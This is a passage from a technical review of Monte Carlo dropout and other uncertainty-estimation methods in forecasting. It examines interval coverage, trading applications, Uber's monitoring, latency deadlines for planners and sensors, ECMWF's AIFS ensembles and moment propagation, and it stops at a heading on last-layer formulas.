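Besher and colleagues state that the COVID-19 intervals they plot have a nominal level of 95%, and their other intervals presumably have the same level. At that level, the dropout intervals for the passenger data should have contained 11 or 12 of the 12 outcomes, but they contained four.

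A missing noise term could explain part of the shortfall. The description of the dropout model includes an LSTM with active dropout but neither a noise output nor a constant noise variance. If the intervals came only from the spread between passes, they left out aleatoric uncertainty. The scores are consistent with this, since the CRPS was about 87% of the average absolute error on both data sets. It would be 100% for a point forecast and about 71% for a well-calibrated Gaussian, so the spread improved the score only a little.

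The network's forecasts were also less accurate. Its average error was 74% larger than the other LSTM's on the passenger data and 58% larger on the COVID-19 data, even though the two were meant to be the same size and make the same number of passes through the training data. An interval around a badly wrong forecast misses the outcome unless the interval is very wide. Uber, which uses MC dropout in its own forecasts, treats model misspecification as a source of uncertainty separate from the weights and the noise.

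Residual intervals, which do include noise, covered only 58% of the passenger outcomes, probably because passenger numbers grew throughout the record and errors on earlier years were a poor guide to errors on the last year. Another LSTM used conformal prediction, which sets the interval width from errors on recent data held back from training. Its intervals covered 92% of the passenger outcomes and had a Winkler score of 166, compared with 1,554 for MC dropout. On the COVID-19 data, the conformal intervals covered every outcome but were so wide that their Winkler score was 2,741, compared with 677 for the residual intervals and 3,718 for MC dropout.

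On the traffic data, dropout and quantile regression had similar coverage, but dropout's Winkler score was 59% higher, so its intervals must have been wider or missed the observed values by more. Coverage at rush hour may also have been lower than the average.

Besher and colleagues call their results illustrative. They trained each model once per data set, with default settings, and forecast from a single starting date. The 23,112 traffic outcomes all come from the same day, so one unusual day could change the coverage at hundreds of sensors at once. Repeating the test from many dates would be practical for the dropout model, which trained on the traffic data in 16 seconds. Retraining it for 100 starting dates would take about 27 minutes on the same GPU. The LSTM was also small, with two layers of 64 units, and no data set was more frequent than hourly. The benchmark therefore provides no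 direct evidence about forecasts made every few milliseconds.

### Position sizes in simulated trading

Financial markets produce much faster data. An exchange keeps a limit order book for each stock. The book lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price and changes with every new order or cancellation. In *BDLOB*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018) applied MC dropout to the order books of five stocks on the London Stock Exchange. Their data cover 2017 and contain more than 134 million quotes, or about 3.5 a second for each stock on average. They trained on the first six months, used the next three for validation and tested on the last three.

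The network predicts whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same. Convolutional layers extract patterns from the order book, and an LSTM models how these patterns develop over time. A single dropout layer between the two parts has a rate of 0.2 and applies one mask to the whole sequence. For each prediction, the program averages the class probabilities from 100 passes. The convolutional layers come before the dropout layer, so they could run once and their output could be reused for all 100 passes.

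Zhang and colleagues also tried concrete dropout, which learns the rate during training, in some of the convolutional layers. The learned rates went towards zero, which they attribute to the large number of observations, an effect the theory predicts. At such rates the passes are almost identical, so running 100 of them gives little more information about epistemic uncertainty than running one. The final model kept its fixed rate of 0.2, chosen by grid search.

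The trading rule uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar{p}_k$ to decide how many shares to trade:

$$H = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

The program trades only if the most likely class is a rise or a fall with a probability above 0.7. It trades 1.5 times the normal size if $H$ is below 0.1, the normal size if $H$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, and half the normal size if $H$ is above 0.9. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy $H$ of 0.64, so the trade is of normal size. The half-size rule would never apply to a new trade with natural logarithms, because $H$ cannot exceed 0.82 when one class has a probability above 0.7. With base-2 logarithms the limit is 1.18, so the rule could apply.

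In the simulation, the entropy rule made more profit per share traded than a rule with only the 0.7 threshold, at a similar level of risk. The 100 passes may not have caused this gain. A trader can also compute an entropy from the class probabilities of a single pass, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a rule that set position sizes this way. The entropy of the averaged probabilities also combines noise with disagreement between passes. The researchers tried mutual information, which measures only the disagreement, but found entropy more consistent.

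A later study separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Spears, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Investment sizing with deep learning prediction uncertainties for high-frequency Eurodollar futures trading*, forecast the prices of nine Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on US dollar interest rates. Together these contracts had about 2.4 million quotes on a typical day in 2018. Each network predicts the next price change and its noise variance, and 30 dropout passes supply the epistemic variance. For an expected price change $\mu$ and a total variance $\sigma^2$, the position size is

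$$\alpha = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples the position. Spears and colleagues derived this rule to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. They tested a plain network and a convolutional LSTM over five months, with noise estimates that either ignored or included correlations between contracts:

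| Network and noise estimate | Sharpe ratio, equal positions | Sized by noise | Sized by noise and dropout spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no correlations | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Convolutional LSTM, no correlations | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Plain, with correlations | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Convolutional LSTM, with correlations | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

The noise estimate raised the Sharpe ratio by between 0.01 and 0.16. Adding the dropout spread changed it by between −0.01 and +0.03, which could easily be chance over five months. A forecaster could get most of the benefit from the noise output, which is available from a single pass. (The strategy with noise alone still averaged its forecasts over the 30 passes, so the study did not test a true single-pass version.)

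Sizing positions by the dropout spread alone did not work. Because the spread left out the noise term, it was sometimes close to zero, and the formula then called for an unreasonably large position.

Both studies calculated profits under simplified market conditions. Zhang and colleagues assumed trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, with no trading costs. Spears and colleagues added costs in steps of 0.005 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). At 0.06 basis points, every strategy they show lost money. The median gap between the buying and selling prices was 0.5 basis points, so a trader who accepted the prices on offer would pay about half the gap, or 0.25 basis points, per trade relative to the midpoint.

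According to both studies, the forecasts could support a market maker, a firm that offers to both buy and sell and earns the gap between the two prices instead of paying it. The simulated returns are therefore useful for comparing position rules but do not show that any of them would make money.

### Passes and speed in trading forecasts

The trading studies suggest that a fast forecaster may not need many passes. Spears and colleagues found a negligible difference in trading performance between 30 and 60 passes. This is partly because the dropout spread contributed little.

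Magris, Shabani and Iosifidis (2022), in *Bayesian Bilinear Neural Network for Predicting the Mid-price Dynamics*, obtained a similar result with a different approximation. They used about 4.5 million order-book events, recorded over ten days for five Helsinki stocks, to predict the direction of the price over the next ten events. They trained a small network with VOGN, a mean-field variational method related to IVON, and drew 50 sets of weights for each forecast. For 96% of the inputs, all 50 draws predicted the same class. Single draws were 77.4% accurate on average, and averaging all 50 gave the same accuracy.

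However, a count of the predicted classes is a poor measure of confidence. In one example, 43 of the 50 draws predicted the same class, although its average probability was only 35%. Most draws gave that class a slightly higher probability than the others. A trader relying on the count would have been 86% confident in the prediction, which turned out to be wrong, when the three classes were almost equally likely.

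Even the averaged probabilities differed only slightly between correct and incorrect forecasts. The predicted class had an average probability of 55% when the forecast was correct and 52% when it was incorrect, so position sizes based on these probabilities would differ little between the two groups.

MC dropout did much worse than VOGN in the same study, with an accuracy of 63.8% after averaging 50 passes. Always predicting "no change" would have been more accurate, since the price did not move in 67% of the test cases. Single dropout passes were 58.1% accurate on average, so combining them helped, but not enough to match that baseline. Magris and colleagues attribute the poor result to the network's single layer, in which deleting units made the predicted class almost random.

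The test may also have put dropout at a disadvantage. Magris and colleagues describe adding it "in the testing phase" to a network trained with Adam, which reached 77.2% without dropout. If they also trained that network without dropout, its weights never adapted to missing units, and the Bayesian derivation does not apply.

None of these three studies reports latency, but their data indicate how much time is available for a forecast. If trading lasts about eight and a half hours a day, ten events in one of the Helsinki stocks take about 3.4 seconds on average. Orders arrive in bursts, so the interval can be far shorter when prices move most.

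Spears and colleagues also found that the more complex networks were clearly more accurate than simple methods when forecasting one event ahead. This advantage began to fade at about ten events, and by 100 events all the models were about equally useless. A forecast has therefore probably lost much of its value if computing it takes as long as ten price changes.

The passes may account for only a small part of that time. The plain network of Spears and colleagues has about 133,000 weights, so 30 passes require roughly 4 million multiplications. This is close to the number for 100 passes of the small German electricity network, so the arithmetic would again take around a microsecond on an idle data-centre GPU. Only a measurement would show how accurate this estimate is in a trading system.

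### Epidemics and electricity

Computing time is less of a problem when data arrive less often. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (Hong and Baker, 2025) forecasts weekly cases of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants, in 34 US states. The network combines decision trees with convolutional layers and an LSTM, and it uses its own forecasts as inputs to reach up to 100 weeks ahead. The 95% intervals come from MC dropout.

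Forecasting 100 weeks with 100 passes for each week would take 20 seconds at 2 milliseconds per pass. A new figure arrives only once a week, so even a very slow implementation would finish in time.

Hong and Baker describe the calibration of the intervals as "empirically reasonable" but give no coverage figure with the results. For higher-stakes decisions, they suggest using deep ensembles or adjusting the intervals afterward. A coverage figure for each forecast distance would be especially useful because errors can build up as the network reuses its own output.

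*AA-Forecast* (Farhangi, Bian and colleagues, 2022) also does not report coverage. It applies MC dropout to hourly electricity use, daily employment during the COVID-19 pandemic and monthly tourism revenue in Florida. At every time step, the program tries nine dropout rates, from 0.1 to 0.9, and uses the one with the smallest spread between passes instead of keeping the rate from training. This requires nine times as many passes as a fixed rate.

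The selection rule looks for the narrowest interval without checking whether outcomes fall inside it, so its choice has no connection to the true uncertainty. For the plain weighted sum discussed earlier, the variance between passes is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the rule would choose 0.1 or 0.9 whatever the data. Real networks are non-linear and can favour other rates.

Farhangi and colleagues treat a smaller standard deviation as an improvement. Their electricity results suggest that the intervals were already too narrow:

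| Method | CRPS | Root mean square error | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with MC dropout at a fixed rate | 0.633 | 1.015 | 0.134 |
| AA-Forecast | 0.493 | 0.894 | 0.081 |

For a calibrated forecast, the last two columns should be similar. With AA-Forecast, the typical error is 11 times the standard deviation. If the errors were Gaussian with a mean of zero, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast would cover about 14% of outcomes. For the fixed-rate LSTM, the same calculation gives about 20%.

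The CRPS improved, but probably because the point forecasts became more accurate. In a test on Florida counties that the network had not seen in training, the rate selection reduced the CRPS from 0.367 to 0.286 and the root mean square error from 0.404 to 0.323, a drop of 0.081 in both. Adding a noise term to either method would correct the intervals more directly and would need no extra passes.

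### Which studies report running times

Besher and colleagues are the only ones here who give a time for producing the forecasts:

| Study | Data | Passes | Coverage | Forecasting time with MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besher and colleagues | Hourly, daily and monthly series | 100 | 91%, 27% and 33% | 0.046 to 0.095 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | London order books | 100 | None, predicts classes | None |
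| Spears and colleagues | Eurodollar quotes | 30 | None | None |
| Magris and colleagues | Helsinki order books | 50 | None, predicts classes | None |
| Hong and Baker | Weekly RSV cases | Not stated with the results | "Reasonable", no figure | None with the results |
| Farhangi and colleagues | Hourly, daily and monthly series | Not stated | None | None |

The studies with the highest-frequency data are among those that report no running times, so they can neither support nor refute the claim that repeated passes are too slow for trading. Coverage figures are nearly as scarce, and the only ones available come from a single run on each data set.

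### Differences between replayed and live data

Replaying recorded data can test whether intervals stay reliable when conditions change, as they did in the last year of the airline record. It can also imitate regular updating of the network. Spears and colleagues trained on all the months up to a certain point, validated on the next month, simulated trading in the month after that, and then repeated the process one month later. This is closer to live use than a single split because the network never learns from data that would not yet have existed.

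Most replays do not test whether the forecast would have been ready in time. Suppose a program needs 20 milliseconds per forecast and 50 quotes arrive within 10 milliseconds. If the program processes them in order, the last forecast is ready about a second late. A replay that waits for each forecast before reading the next quote would report the same accuracy however long the forecasts took. To include the delay, a researcher can feed in the quotes at their recorded times and apply each forecast to the price when the calculation finishes. This kind of replay has to run on the hardware intended for live use.

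Recorded inputs may also be better than live ones. Health authorities often revise case counts for weeks after publishing them, and a recorded series usually contains the final figures. In one of their tests, Hong and Baker gave the network the actual cases for the latest 16 weeks, which assumes that reports arrive almost immediately. For long forecasts, a test on recorded data can also use the actual temperatures for the following January. A hospital planning in the summer has to forecast those temperatures, and the extra uncertainty should widen the hospital's prediction intervals.

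In trading, the forecaster's own actions also affect the outcome. A large order can move the price, and sellers are most likely to accept a market maker's offer to buy when the price is about to fall. A recorded order book does not show how the market would have responded to the forecaster's orders. A replay can therefore measure the coverage of a price forecast fairly well, but its estimate of the profit from trading on that forecast is much less certain.

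## Forecasting systems in operation and their deadlines

### Uber's trip forecasts

One of the few public accounts of MC dropout in live use comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. Its earlier neural network forecast demand without an uncertainty estimate and caused many false alarms on holidays, when forecasts are least reliable. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017) describes a network that adds prediction intervals.

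The network has two parts. An encoder with two LSTM layers reads the last 28 days of completed trips in a city and compresses them into a short list of numbers. A prediction network with three layers uses this list, along with information such as holidays, to forecast the next day's trips. Zhu and Laptev trained the encoder first, together with a decoder that had to continue the series from the list, and then discarded the decoder.

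The interval allows for three sources of error:

1. **Model uncertainty.** Dropout stays on in the prediction network.
2. **Misspecification**, which here means that the new data come from a different population than the training data. Dropout also stays on in the encoder, where it disturbs the compressed description of the input.
3. **Noise.** The program runs the network with dropout off on validation examples and averages the squared errors.

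The variance of the passes combines the first two sources. The program adds a constant noise variance to it, as in the usual formula, but uses the average squared validation error instead of $1/\tau$, so the noise variance doesn't depend on the prior length-scale or the weight decay. It is slightly too high on average because validation errors also include the model's own mistakes.

Zhu and Laptev tested the intervals over about eight months in eight North American cities, with a dropout rate of 5%:

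| Included in the interval | Average coverage | Chicago | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in both parts | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Dropout in both parts, plus noise | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

Average coverage is almost exactly right, but coverage varies between cities. The percentages are consistent with 263 forecasts per city, which would give a standard error of about 1.3 points if the forecasts were independent. Chicago's coverage is more than three standard errors too low, and Boston's is about three too high. The noise formula averages over the whole validation set, so if all the cities shared one noise level, that level may have been too low for Chicago and too high for Boston.

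The increase from 78% to 91% shows that dropout in the encoder widens the intervals, but not that it detects misspecification. To detect misspecification, the intervals would have to widen most when the input is unlike the training data. New Year's Eve had the widest intervals of six holidays, and Uber's forecasters already knew it was the hardest day to predict. But the network also received holiday information directly, so the encoder may not be responsible for the wider intervals that day.

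Zhu and Laptev did not test an interval based on the noise term alone, which would need only one pass. If the errors were Gaussian and the intervals had a constant width, their coverage figures would imply that such an interval covers about 71% of outcomes and that the spread between passes supplies about 70% of the variance. In the magnetic-materials network of Wager and colleagues, the spread supplied 8%. On this rough estimate, the repeated passes were worth their computing time.

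### Uber's alarms and their running time

Uber also used the method to monitor millions of metrics from its own services. The program raised an alarm when a value fell outside its 95% interval. According to Zhu and Laptev, it made a few hundred passes for each metric and refreshed the interval every few minutes. The uncertainty calculation took less than ten milliseconds per metric. Pasqua and Chen give the number of passes as 500 in a later talk, *Detecting time series anomalies at Uber scale with recurrent neural networks*.

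Five hundred passes in ten milliseconds would leave 20 microseconds for each, which is possible because the networks are small. Judging by its layer sizes, the trip network has roughly 120,000 weights, about as many as the plain network that Spears and colleagues used for futures prices.

Zhu and Laptev wanted each interval computed within a few milliseconds, although the data arrived only once a minute, because they had so many metrics. If one processor needs ten milliseconds per metric, a million metrics take 10,000 seconds, so refreshing all of them every five minutes requires about 33 processors. Pasqua and Chen mention more than a billion series to monitor, which would require about 33,000 processors if every series went through this network, though their platform also used other models. At this scale, repeated passes mainly increase the computing bill.

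The passes added almost no delay to a single alarm because the network forecast the next 30 minutes in advance. When each new value arrived, the program already had an interval and only had to compare the value with it. Any forecaster who predicts further ahead than the time between updates can do the same if slightly older inputs are acceptable.

In a test on 100 metrics, 17 of which had real anomalies, the program raised 21 alarms and caught all 17. Four false alarms among 83 normal metrics is a rate of about 5%, which is what a calibrated 95% interval should produce if the program checks each metric once. Anomalies are much rarer in live use. If one metric in 1,000 were anomalous, the same rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each real one. Pasqua and Chen adjust the confidence level to make the alarms more or less sensitive. Across all metrics, Zhu and Laptev report a 4% improvement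 in precision (the share of alarms that are real) over the previous method, but they do not give the precision itself.

It is unclear how long Uber kept using the network. In an account of its anomaly-detection platform, Uber (2018) names two forecasting models, TimeTravel and AutoStatic, and does not mention a neural network. Uber's *uVitals* (2023) describes another monitoring system, for smaller problems that often take more than a day to notice. Its engineers chose a classical method that splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. Uber does not say in either account that it replaced the dropout network.

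### Deadlines in self-driving vehicles

Business monitoring usually runs on a timescale of minutes. Walmart's system, described in *Anomaly Detection for Incident Response at Scale* (2024), starts a new round of checks every minute. A vehicle's planner has much less time, because it typically has to produce a new path about ten times a second.

Some planners don't have time for even a second pass through the network. *MPCFormer* (2025) describes a system that plans every 200 milliseconds. When it plans five seconds ahead, the network takes 59.6 milliseconds and a conventional planner takes another 95.0, for a total of 154.6. Running the network twice in sequence would bring the total to 214.2 milliseconds, which exceeds the 200-millisecond deadline.

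The planner in *GridDriver* (2026) receives new sensor data every 100 milliseconds and takes 32.7 milliseconds per planning pass on a consumer GPU, down from 56.0 before optimisation. Three passes in sequence would just fit within the 100 milliseconds if nothing else used that GPU, but fifty would take 1.6 seconds.

Other planners already use their available time to evaluate a network repeatedly for a different purpose. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a diffusion planner that needs 15 steps for each path. On a test vehicle, a compressed version took about 93 milliseconds from input to path. A separate chassis controller runs every 20 milliseconds or less, so the network has to meet only the longer of the car's two deadlines.

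Repeated passes fit a deadline more easily when the repeated part of the network is small. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveAnchor*, describe a planner from the Chinese delivery company Meituan that encodes the scene once and then makes four short calls to correct the path. On a vehicle computer, the four calls take 2.06 milliseconds in total, not counting the encoding and the final choice of path. At that rate, 50 calls would take about 26 milliseconds, about a quarter of a 100-millisecond cycle. MC dropout confined to the last layers could save time in the same way.

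Uber's self-driving unit chose a single-pass estimate. Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving*, predicted where nearby vehicles would be over the next three seconds, using tracking data that could arrive ten times a second. Their network has an extra output for the standard deviation of the position error at each future step. They cite the 2016 dropout paper, but this output measures only aleatoric uncertainty. They preferred a simple network because time limits on board were strict and because simple networks are easier to debug.

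The amount of computation also grows with the number of vehicles, because the network needs a separate image of the surroundings for each one it tracks. With 40 vehicles nearby, 50 dropout passes would mean 2,000 image evaluations every tenth of a second. Uber's monitoring team could spread the work for its metrics over minutes and many servers, but a car has to finish all its forecasts within one cycle on its onboard computers.

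### Worked latency budgets

Suppose one pass takes 2 milliseconds and a GPU can run fifty passes as one batch in 6 milliseconds. Running the fifty passes in sequence would take 100 milliseconds. The table compares these times with typical deadlines. The deadlines for electricity load, radar, grid sensors and trading are round numbers for the type of work, not any particular operator's requirements.

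| Forecast | Time available | One pass | 50 in sequence | 50 in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's electricity load | Hours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rainfall from the latest radar scan | 5 minutes | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Business metrics | 1 minute | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Vehicle planning, 10 times a second | 100 ms | Fits | No time for other work | Fits |
| Grid sensors, 60 readings a second | 16.7 ms | Fits | Too slow | Fits |
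| Fast automated trading | 10 microseconds | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

Dropout is usable for the grid sensors only if the passes run as a batch. In sequence, only eight passes fit between readings. Six processors could keep up by taking readings in turn, but each forecast would still arrive 100 milliseconds after its reading, when six newer readings had come in. A batch on one GPU takes 6 milliseconds, which leaves about 10 milliseconds to receive the data and send the result.

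In the trading row, the plain network is already 200 times too slow for the 10-microsecond deadline. On a chip that runs a pass in 1 microsecond, the plain network would meet the deadline, but dropout's 50 sequential passes would take 50 microseconds and miss it.

The general condition is simple. Let $d$ be the deadline, $o$ the time for all other work, $c$ the time for one pass and $C_T$ the time for $T$ passes on the available hardware. The overhead of repeated passes decides whether a forecaster can use the method only if

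$$o + c \le d < o + C_T$$

With these figures and no other work, the plain network meets deadlines from 2 to 100 milliseconds that sequential passes miss. For a batch, the range is 2 to 6 milliseconds. At shorter deadlines the plain network fails too, and at longer ones the passes affect only the computing bill. The *MPCFormer* system has a deadline short enough that even two sequential passes would miss it, while the deadline for Uber's monitoring is far above the range.

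### Injected noise in operational weather forecasts

Weather services have long used repeated runs to estimate uncertainty. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the second version took over on 12 May 2026. It produces 51 global forecasts four times a day, each extending 15 days ahead in six-hour steps.

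The differences between the 51 forecasts, called members, come partly from slightly different starting conditions and partly from random noise inside the network. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, explain how the noise works in the first version:

1. At each step, the program draws random numbers for every point on the network's internal grid, separately for each member.
2. A small network transforms these numbers.
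3. The results adjust the scaling of values inside the main network's layers.
4. The network outputs the weather six hours later, which becomes the input to the next step.

During training, the program runs a few members from the same starting point and scores them as a group, using a version of the CRPS. The network therefore learns how much the noise should change the forecast, whereas ordinary dropout training penalises any spread.

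The score had to be chosen carefully because the operational model trained with only two members. The usual formula for the CRPS subtracts a quarter of the distance between two members, while an unbiased version subtracts half, so training with the usual formula would produce members that are too similar. But with the unbiased version, if one member matches the outcome exactly, the score is zero however far off the other member is. Lang and colleagues therefore combine 95% of the unbiased score with 5% of the usual one, so a stray member still incurs a small penalty.

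This noise-based method still needs repeated passes. A 15-day forecast has 60 six-hour steps, so 51 members need 3,060 network evaluations, the same number as MC dropout with 51 masks. The method needs less computation than diffusion models, which ECMWF had also tested. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) note that diffusion needs many evaluations for every step of every member, and report that the noise-based model was also more accurate.

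A new forecast starts every six hours, which leaves ample time to run the ensemble. Lang and colleagues measured about four minutes for one 15-day member on an A100 GPU, including reading and writing the data. One GPU would need 3.4 hours for all 51 members, but the members do not depend on one another, so 51 GPUs would need only about four minutes. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) said that the new system was more than ten times faster than its physics-based ensemble and used about a thousandth of the energy.

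The calibration is good but not perfect. Lang and Magnusson report improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble for conditions above the surface, but for several of these variables the spread is larger than the typical error. They suspect the cause is the starting conditions, which contain extra variation designed for the less accurate physics-based model. All ensemble members also share the same weights, so the spread can miss errors common to all of them. For example, after the seventh day the first version sometimes forecast temperatures too low around the Red Sea.

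ECMWF is now extending the approach to experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which it announced on 4 December in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). The model advances in 24-hour steps, so each ensemble member needs only about 40 evaluations in sequence, and errors have fewer chances to build up.

None of these ECMWF accounts compares injected noise with MC dropout, so the choice of injected noise does not show that dropout was too slow or poorly calibrated for weather forecasting. Lang and colleagues say that earlier ensembles of separately trained weather networks tended to have too little spread. Those networks were trained to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts that resemble one another.

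### Gaps in the public record

Of these systems, only Uber's combines MC dropout with a published running time, and its figures are rounded. Zhu and Laptev do not name the processor or give the time for a single pass, and their coverage results come from daily trip data, not the minute-by-minute metrics the live system monitored. The vehicle planners have precise timings but do not use dropout, so their times for repeated passes have to be calculated.

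Companies also have little reason to publish methods they tried and abandoned, and trading firms have good reason to keep successful ones secret. The lack of published MC dropout systems with millisecond deadlines is therefore weak evidence that the repeated forward passes are too slow. Some teams may have rejected the method because its intervals were unreliable, and others may use it without saying so.

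## Experiments that try to cut the cost

A forecaster who has no time for 50 or 100 passes can calculate the spread with a formula, rerun only the last part of the network, or make fewer passes. The forecaster can also give up the posterior and set the interval from recent errors. All of these save time, but some of the reported savings depend heavily on how many passes the comparison used.

### Carrying a mean and a variance through the network

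Moment propagation calculates the mean and variance that repeated passes would estimate. The network processes each input once, but every unit passes on a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ instead of a single number. A dropout layer with rate $p$ changes them to

$$m' = (1-p)\,m, \qquad v' = (1-p)\,v + p(1-p)\,m^2$$

and a weighted sum changes them to

$$m' = \sum_j w_j m_j + b, \qquad v' = \sum_j w_j^2 v_j$$

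In the earlier example, three units had outputs of 4, 2 and 5. With $p = 0.5$, their means after dropout are 2, 1 and 2.5, and their variances are 4, 1 and 6.25. Weights of 3, 1 and −2 give a sum with mean 6 + 1 − 5 = 2 and variance 36 + 1 + 25 = 62. Running all eight thinned networks gives the same mean and variance, so these two steps are exact here.

The rectifier needs an approximation. If the sum is Gaussian with standard deviation $s = \sqrt{v}$, then the rectifier's output has

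$$m' = m\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right), \qquad v' = (m^2 + v)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right) + m s\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right) - m'^2$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. The result is a mean of 4.24 and a variance of 27.7. The eight thinned networks give 4.25 and 27.4, while ordinary weight scaling gives an output of 2. The Gaussian assumption works well here even though the sum can take only a handful of values.

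The assumption of independence can cause larger errors. Suppose two units in the next layer both receive this sum, and their outputs always rise and fall by the same amount. If a later unit adds the outputs, the true variance is four times that of one output, but the formula gives only twice. If the later unit subtracts one output from the other, the true variance is zero, but the formula still gives twice the variance of one output.

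Tracking the covariance of every pair of units avoids this error. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) did this for small regression networks. On the Boston house prices, the calculation took 0.06 seconds, compared with 3.47 for MC dropout, but its log-likelihood was lower, at −2.65 compared with −2.55. For image networks, the paper kept only the variances, because the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of units. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, updating the full matrix takes at least a billion multiplications, which is the number needed for 1,000 ordinary passes through that layer.

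### How much time moment propagation saves

Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023), in *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks*, assumed independence and applied the formulas to networks already trained with dropout, without retraining them. They compared the results with 10,000 passes of MC dropout. The third column below gives the measured time divided by 100, which assumes time is proportional to the number of passes. All times are for a whole test set.

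| Data set | 10,000 passes | 100 passes, estimated | Moment propagation | Log-likelihood, passes | Log-likelihood, propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.51 s | 0.03 s | 0.04 s | −2.57 | −2.56 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.84 s | 0.03 s | 0.04 s | −1.95 | −2.01 |
| Naval engines | 9.69 s | 0.10 s | 0.04 s | 4.36 | 3.60 |
| Protein structure | 31.38 s | 0.31 s | 0.05 s | −2.90 | −2.91 |

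Moment propagation was between 63 and 628 times faster than 10,000 passes on these datasets, but few forecasters would make that many. Compared with 100 passes, it is estimated to be about six times faster on the protein data and no faster on the Boston data. The forecasts were about equally good except on the naval data, where the inputs determine the outcome without noise.

Brach and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 image classes and checked whether its uncertainty could separate those classes from the other five. Moment propagation did as well as about 20 dropout passes, and 30 passes did slightly better.

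In *Favour*, Ahle, Karimi and Tang (2023) argue that the independence assumption loses too much accuracy to beat plain sampling. They propose a compromise that keeps all the variances and a few of the strongest patterns of correlation. They say it matches the quality of 10 to 100 sampling passes with the computation of two or three. However, they also compared it with MC dropout at similar computation, by training dropout networks on handwritten digits and testing whether four uncertainty measures could pick out photographs of clothing. Across three dropout rates, MC dropout did better than their method in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

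### Tests on larger networks and rare outcomes

The early tests used small or simple networks. Large models also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each set of values by its own mean and spread. They also have many layers, over which small errors accumulate. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) added a formula for normalisation and a few scaling factors, which they fitted to held-out data to correct the variance as it passes through the network. They started from networks trained with the IVON optimiser and ran six tests on images and on questions about images.

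Moment propagation took between 2.2 and 2.9 times as long as one pass. It had a better log-likelihood than four draws of the weights in all six tests and a lower calibration error in four of them. Part of the advantage comes from the held-out data, which the sampled predictions did not use. The average calibration error was 2.2% for both methods, but it rose to 4.1% for moment propagation without any fitted factors. Four draws are also few for a comparison, since Shen and colleagues used 64 in their image tests with IVON. Moment propagation roughly doubles the memory needed. None of the six tests involved forecasting a quantity.

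A mean and a variance also give little information about rare outcomes. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a sine wave with a gap in the inputs. Two moment-propagation methods agreed with 100,000 draws from the same network where there were data, but their intervals were too narrow in the gap, where the output was less Gaussian.

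An alternative method calculates the whole distribution of the output using the characteristic function, a transform that turns the distribution of a sum of independent quantities into a simple product. In a network for French car insurance claims, moment propagation and 1,000 random draws both underestimated the probability of a claim above €80,000 from high-risk drivers by a factor of about $10^8$. Sampling needed $10^{11}$ draws to agree with the exact calculation. These errors are measured against the probability implied by the fitted network, which may differ from the true frequency of such claims. However, the exact method also gave the largest held-out claims far more probability than the competing methods did.

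On eight regression data sets, MC dropout with 100 passes took 40 times as long per prediction as this method on one processor core, and its average rank for log-likelihood was worse (4.63 against 2.75, where 1 is best). An ensemble of five took 1.9 times as long as this method and ranked slightly better, at 2.63. The method's calculation is exact for a single random layer whose units are independent. Thompson and colleagues consider the missing correlations its greatest limitation, because correlations matter most for unfamiliar inputs.

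*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) compares several Gaussian formulas on two regression datasets and finds that matching the mean and variance exactly comes closest to repeated sampling. This method is still approximate in a Bayesian network, because multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain input does not give a Gaussian.

### Repeating only the last layers

When dropout acts only near the output and the earlier layers run once, the total time is

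$$c_{\text{shared}} + T \times c_{\text{end}}$$

If a full pass takes 2 milliseconds and the last layers account for 5% of that, running the earlier layers once and the last layers fifty times would take 1.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 6.9 milliseconds, compared with 100 for fifty full passes. This would meet the 16.7-millisecond deadline for grid sensors even if the fifty repeats ran one after another.

When dropout is applied only to the last layer, the shared layers before it contribute no uncertainty. This method did badly when Ovadia and colleagues tested it on distorted images. The poor result may be due partly to dropout itself, since a last layer is simple enough to allow a better approximation than dropout.

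### Exact formulas for the last layer

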